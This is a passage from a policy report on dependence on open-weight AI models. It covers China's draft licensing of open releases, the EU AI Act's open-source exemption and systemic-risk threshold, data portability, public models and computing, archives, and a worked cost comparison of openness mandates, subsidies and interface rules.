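| New open-weight release | Near-automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Other installation abroad | Licence |

The draft therefore falls far short of halting open releases. The CCTV-linked account reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas, though neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. The Straits Times' opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so.

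The government could later restrict foreign users' access to open weights without a new ban, by making licence approval slower or stricter. The draft leaves API access, the kind that creates the most dependence, outside its controls. Foreign customers could therefore keep using the strongest Chinese models but would have to rely on the developer for every request.

### What a halt would mean for researchers

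If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, researchers would keep the copies they had already downloaded. The October draft does not restrict public weights, and foreign hosts could keep offering them. But researchers would get no new Qwen or DeepSeek weights unless the policy changed.

The effect on language-model research would be large, since about 27% of single-family papers in Dunivin's count for the first half of 2026 used a Chinese open-weight model (60.5% of the 44.0% that used any open-weight model). Researchers would feel the loss gradually. Language models released in 2023 reached their peak use in papers after about a year and a half. At that pace, a model published in December 2026 would peak in mid-2028, and the lack of a successor might not show clearly in the counts until then.

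Users of old image classifiers would hardly notice, but researchers who need strong models they can change or inspect would have to use open ones from the United States and Europe.

Governments that build national models would be exposed too. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* indexes 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which concern language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half depend at least partly on somebody else's release. Singapore's national programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen.

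### What the European Union lifts from open models

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) from its rules, including models that foreign developers offer in the EU. A model counts as open-source under the Act if its licence lets people use, change and share it and the developer publishes the weights and basic information about its architecture and use. Developers don't have to supply the training code or the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires, so many models that are only open-weight can qualify.

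The exemption depends on whether the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
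| A policy to comply with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The relief ends once a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for a language model is

calculations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

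Training the Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not especially risky, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as risky. China's reported threshold is ten times higher.

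A developer can also lose the exemption through its licence terms or by charging for access to the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use based on the number of users or requires separate commercial agreements for certain uses. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 both have such terms, so they probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download them.

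These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so it generally does not apply to a laboratory that trains a model for its own experiments.

The exemption makes open release cheaper but does not require anyone to release a model. It also gives developers little reason to publish all their training data, since they can qualify without doing so.

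### Rules on moving data and connecting software

Portability rules reduce dependence on cloud companies and other services that store customers' data. The EU's Data Act is the largest example. Since September 2025, it has required cloud companies to let customers leave after at most two months' notice and normally to complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies may no longer charge customers for switching.

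The main weakness of requiring free data transfer is that data is only part of what ties a customer to an AI supplier. Suppose a hospital would pay €8,000 to move its records and €60,000 to test a new model on them. Free data transfer would remove less than an eighth of the total cost. A right to take away a fine-tuned model would also help little if the supplier handed over only the adapter and not the base model.

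Rules on interfaces can make it easier to reconnect software. A regulator could require large suppliers to publish complete specifications and keep them stable for a fixed period. The Microsoft case suggests the regulator would also have to police the price and quality of those specifications. Imposing a standard too early could also stop developers from improving the design.

### Public models and public computing

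A publicly funded open model reduces dependence on whether a company publishes its next version. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the public supercomputer Alps. They also published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data, so another institution could build a successor if the Swiss project ended.

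Public models are hard to keep competitive. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model, and if researchers find a public model outdated after two years, replacing it will take new funding every two years. Apertus is more useful where its openness matters more than its rank on general tests, such as in studies of how training data affects a model's answers, but it does not reduce dependence on Nvidia.

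Public computing helps researchers who can download a model but can't run it. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation and other agencies started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on public and donated computers. An official task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot is much smaller and relies partly on companies, including Nvidia, which pledged $30 million in computing and software. A supplier that donates computing time also gets researchers used to its products, and it can stop donating. Some donations are credits for closed models, which do not reduce dependence on those models' developers.

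A government with a limited budget has to choose between training models and running them. If several good open models exist, a shared computer to run them on would probably help more scientists than another model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and American developers released few, a publicly funded model would become much more valuable.

### Archives and journal rules

An archive protects researchers from losing a particular version of a model. Zenodo, a free repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN, stores research files and gives each deposit a permanent identifier. Its standard limit of 50 gigabytes per deposit is more than enough for an 8-billion-weight model but too small for a 70-billion-weight one, which needs about 140 gigabytes.

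An archive can't preserve GPT or Claude for outside researchers, because it can hold only files that somebody is allowed to deposit. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise doesn't give outsiders access to retired models. A stronger arrangement would let a trusted public body run a retired model for researchers who need to repeat a published experiment. The developer could keep the weights secret, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware and keep old software working.

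Journals can make dependence visible and sometimes reduce it. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for medical studies published in 2025, has 19 main items, including details of the model and version. If authors follow it, readers can tell whether an experiment used a model that still exists. But reporting these details doesn't keep the model available, and journals have to check that authors comply.

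A rule on model choice would go further. Software engineering researchers have proposed that studies of closed models include an open model for comparison. This would be better than banning closed models, which would prevent scientists from studying widely used systems. Running the open model as well might cost less than a dollar for a small project but thousands of dollars for a long experiment with agents, so a funder that requires it should also pay for it.

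### Why a mandate, a subsidy and an interface rule work differently

An openness mandate requires a developer to publish its model, a subsidy makes the model cheaper to use, and an interface rule makes it easier to connect software to a different model. These policies affect a customer's choices differently, although governments can present all three as support for open or affordable AI.

Suppose a hospital pays $5,000 a month for a closed model. A rival model would cost $4,000 a month, but the hospital would have to spend $12,000 to reconnect its software and $18,000 to test the new model. Over two years, the lower price would save $24,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost of switching, so the hospital stays.

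Now consider three policies. The interface rule cuts the cost of reconnecting from $12,000 to $2,000. The subsidy pays 40% of the bill for any model. The mandate makes the developer publish the weights and let others host them, and a new host offers the same model for $3,500 a month, with only $3,000 in moving costs:

| Policy | Best available move | Lower bills over two years | Cost of moving | Net gain |
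|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rival model | $24,000 | $30,000 | −$6,000 |
| Interface rule | Rival model | $24,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 40% subsidy | Rival model | $14,400 | $30,000 | −$15,600 |
| Openness mandate | Same model, new host | $36,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |

The subsidy saves the hospital money but gives it less reason to switch, because it shrinks the price difference between the two models. A fixed grant of $2,000 a month would leave that difference unchanged. A grant restricted to testing alternatives would reduce dependence more, because $6,000 would be enough for the switch to break even.

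The mandate looks best in this example because the example assumes that the developer would still make the model and offer it on the same terms. In theory, a developer that can no longer lock in its customers may charge more at the start, which can leave society worse off. A general mandate would also cover models whose release could help attackers. The interface rule brings a smaller gain but applies to closed models without requiring their developers to publish anything.

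The mandate would also leave the hospital dependent on the original developer for the next version, and a foreign developer could avoid the mandate by not offering that version in the country.
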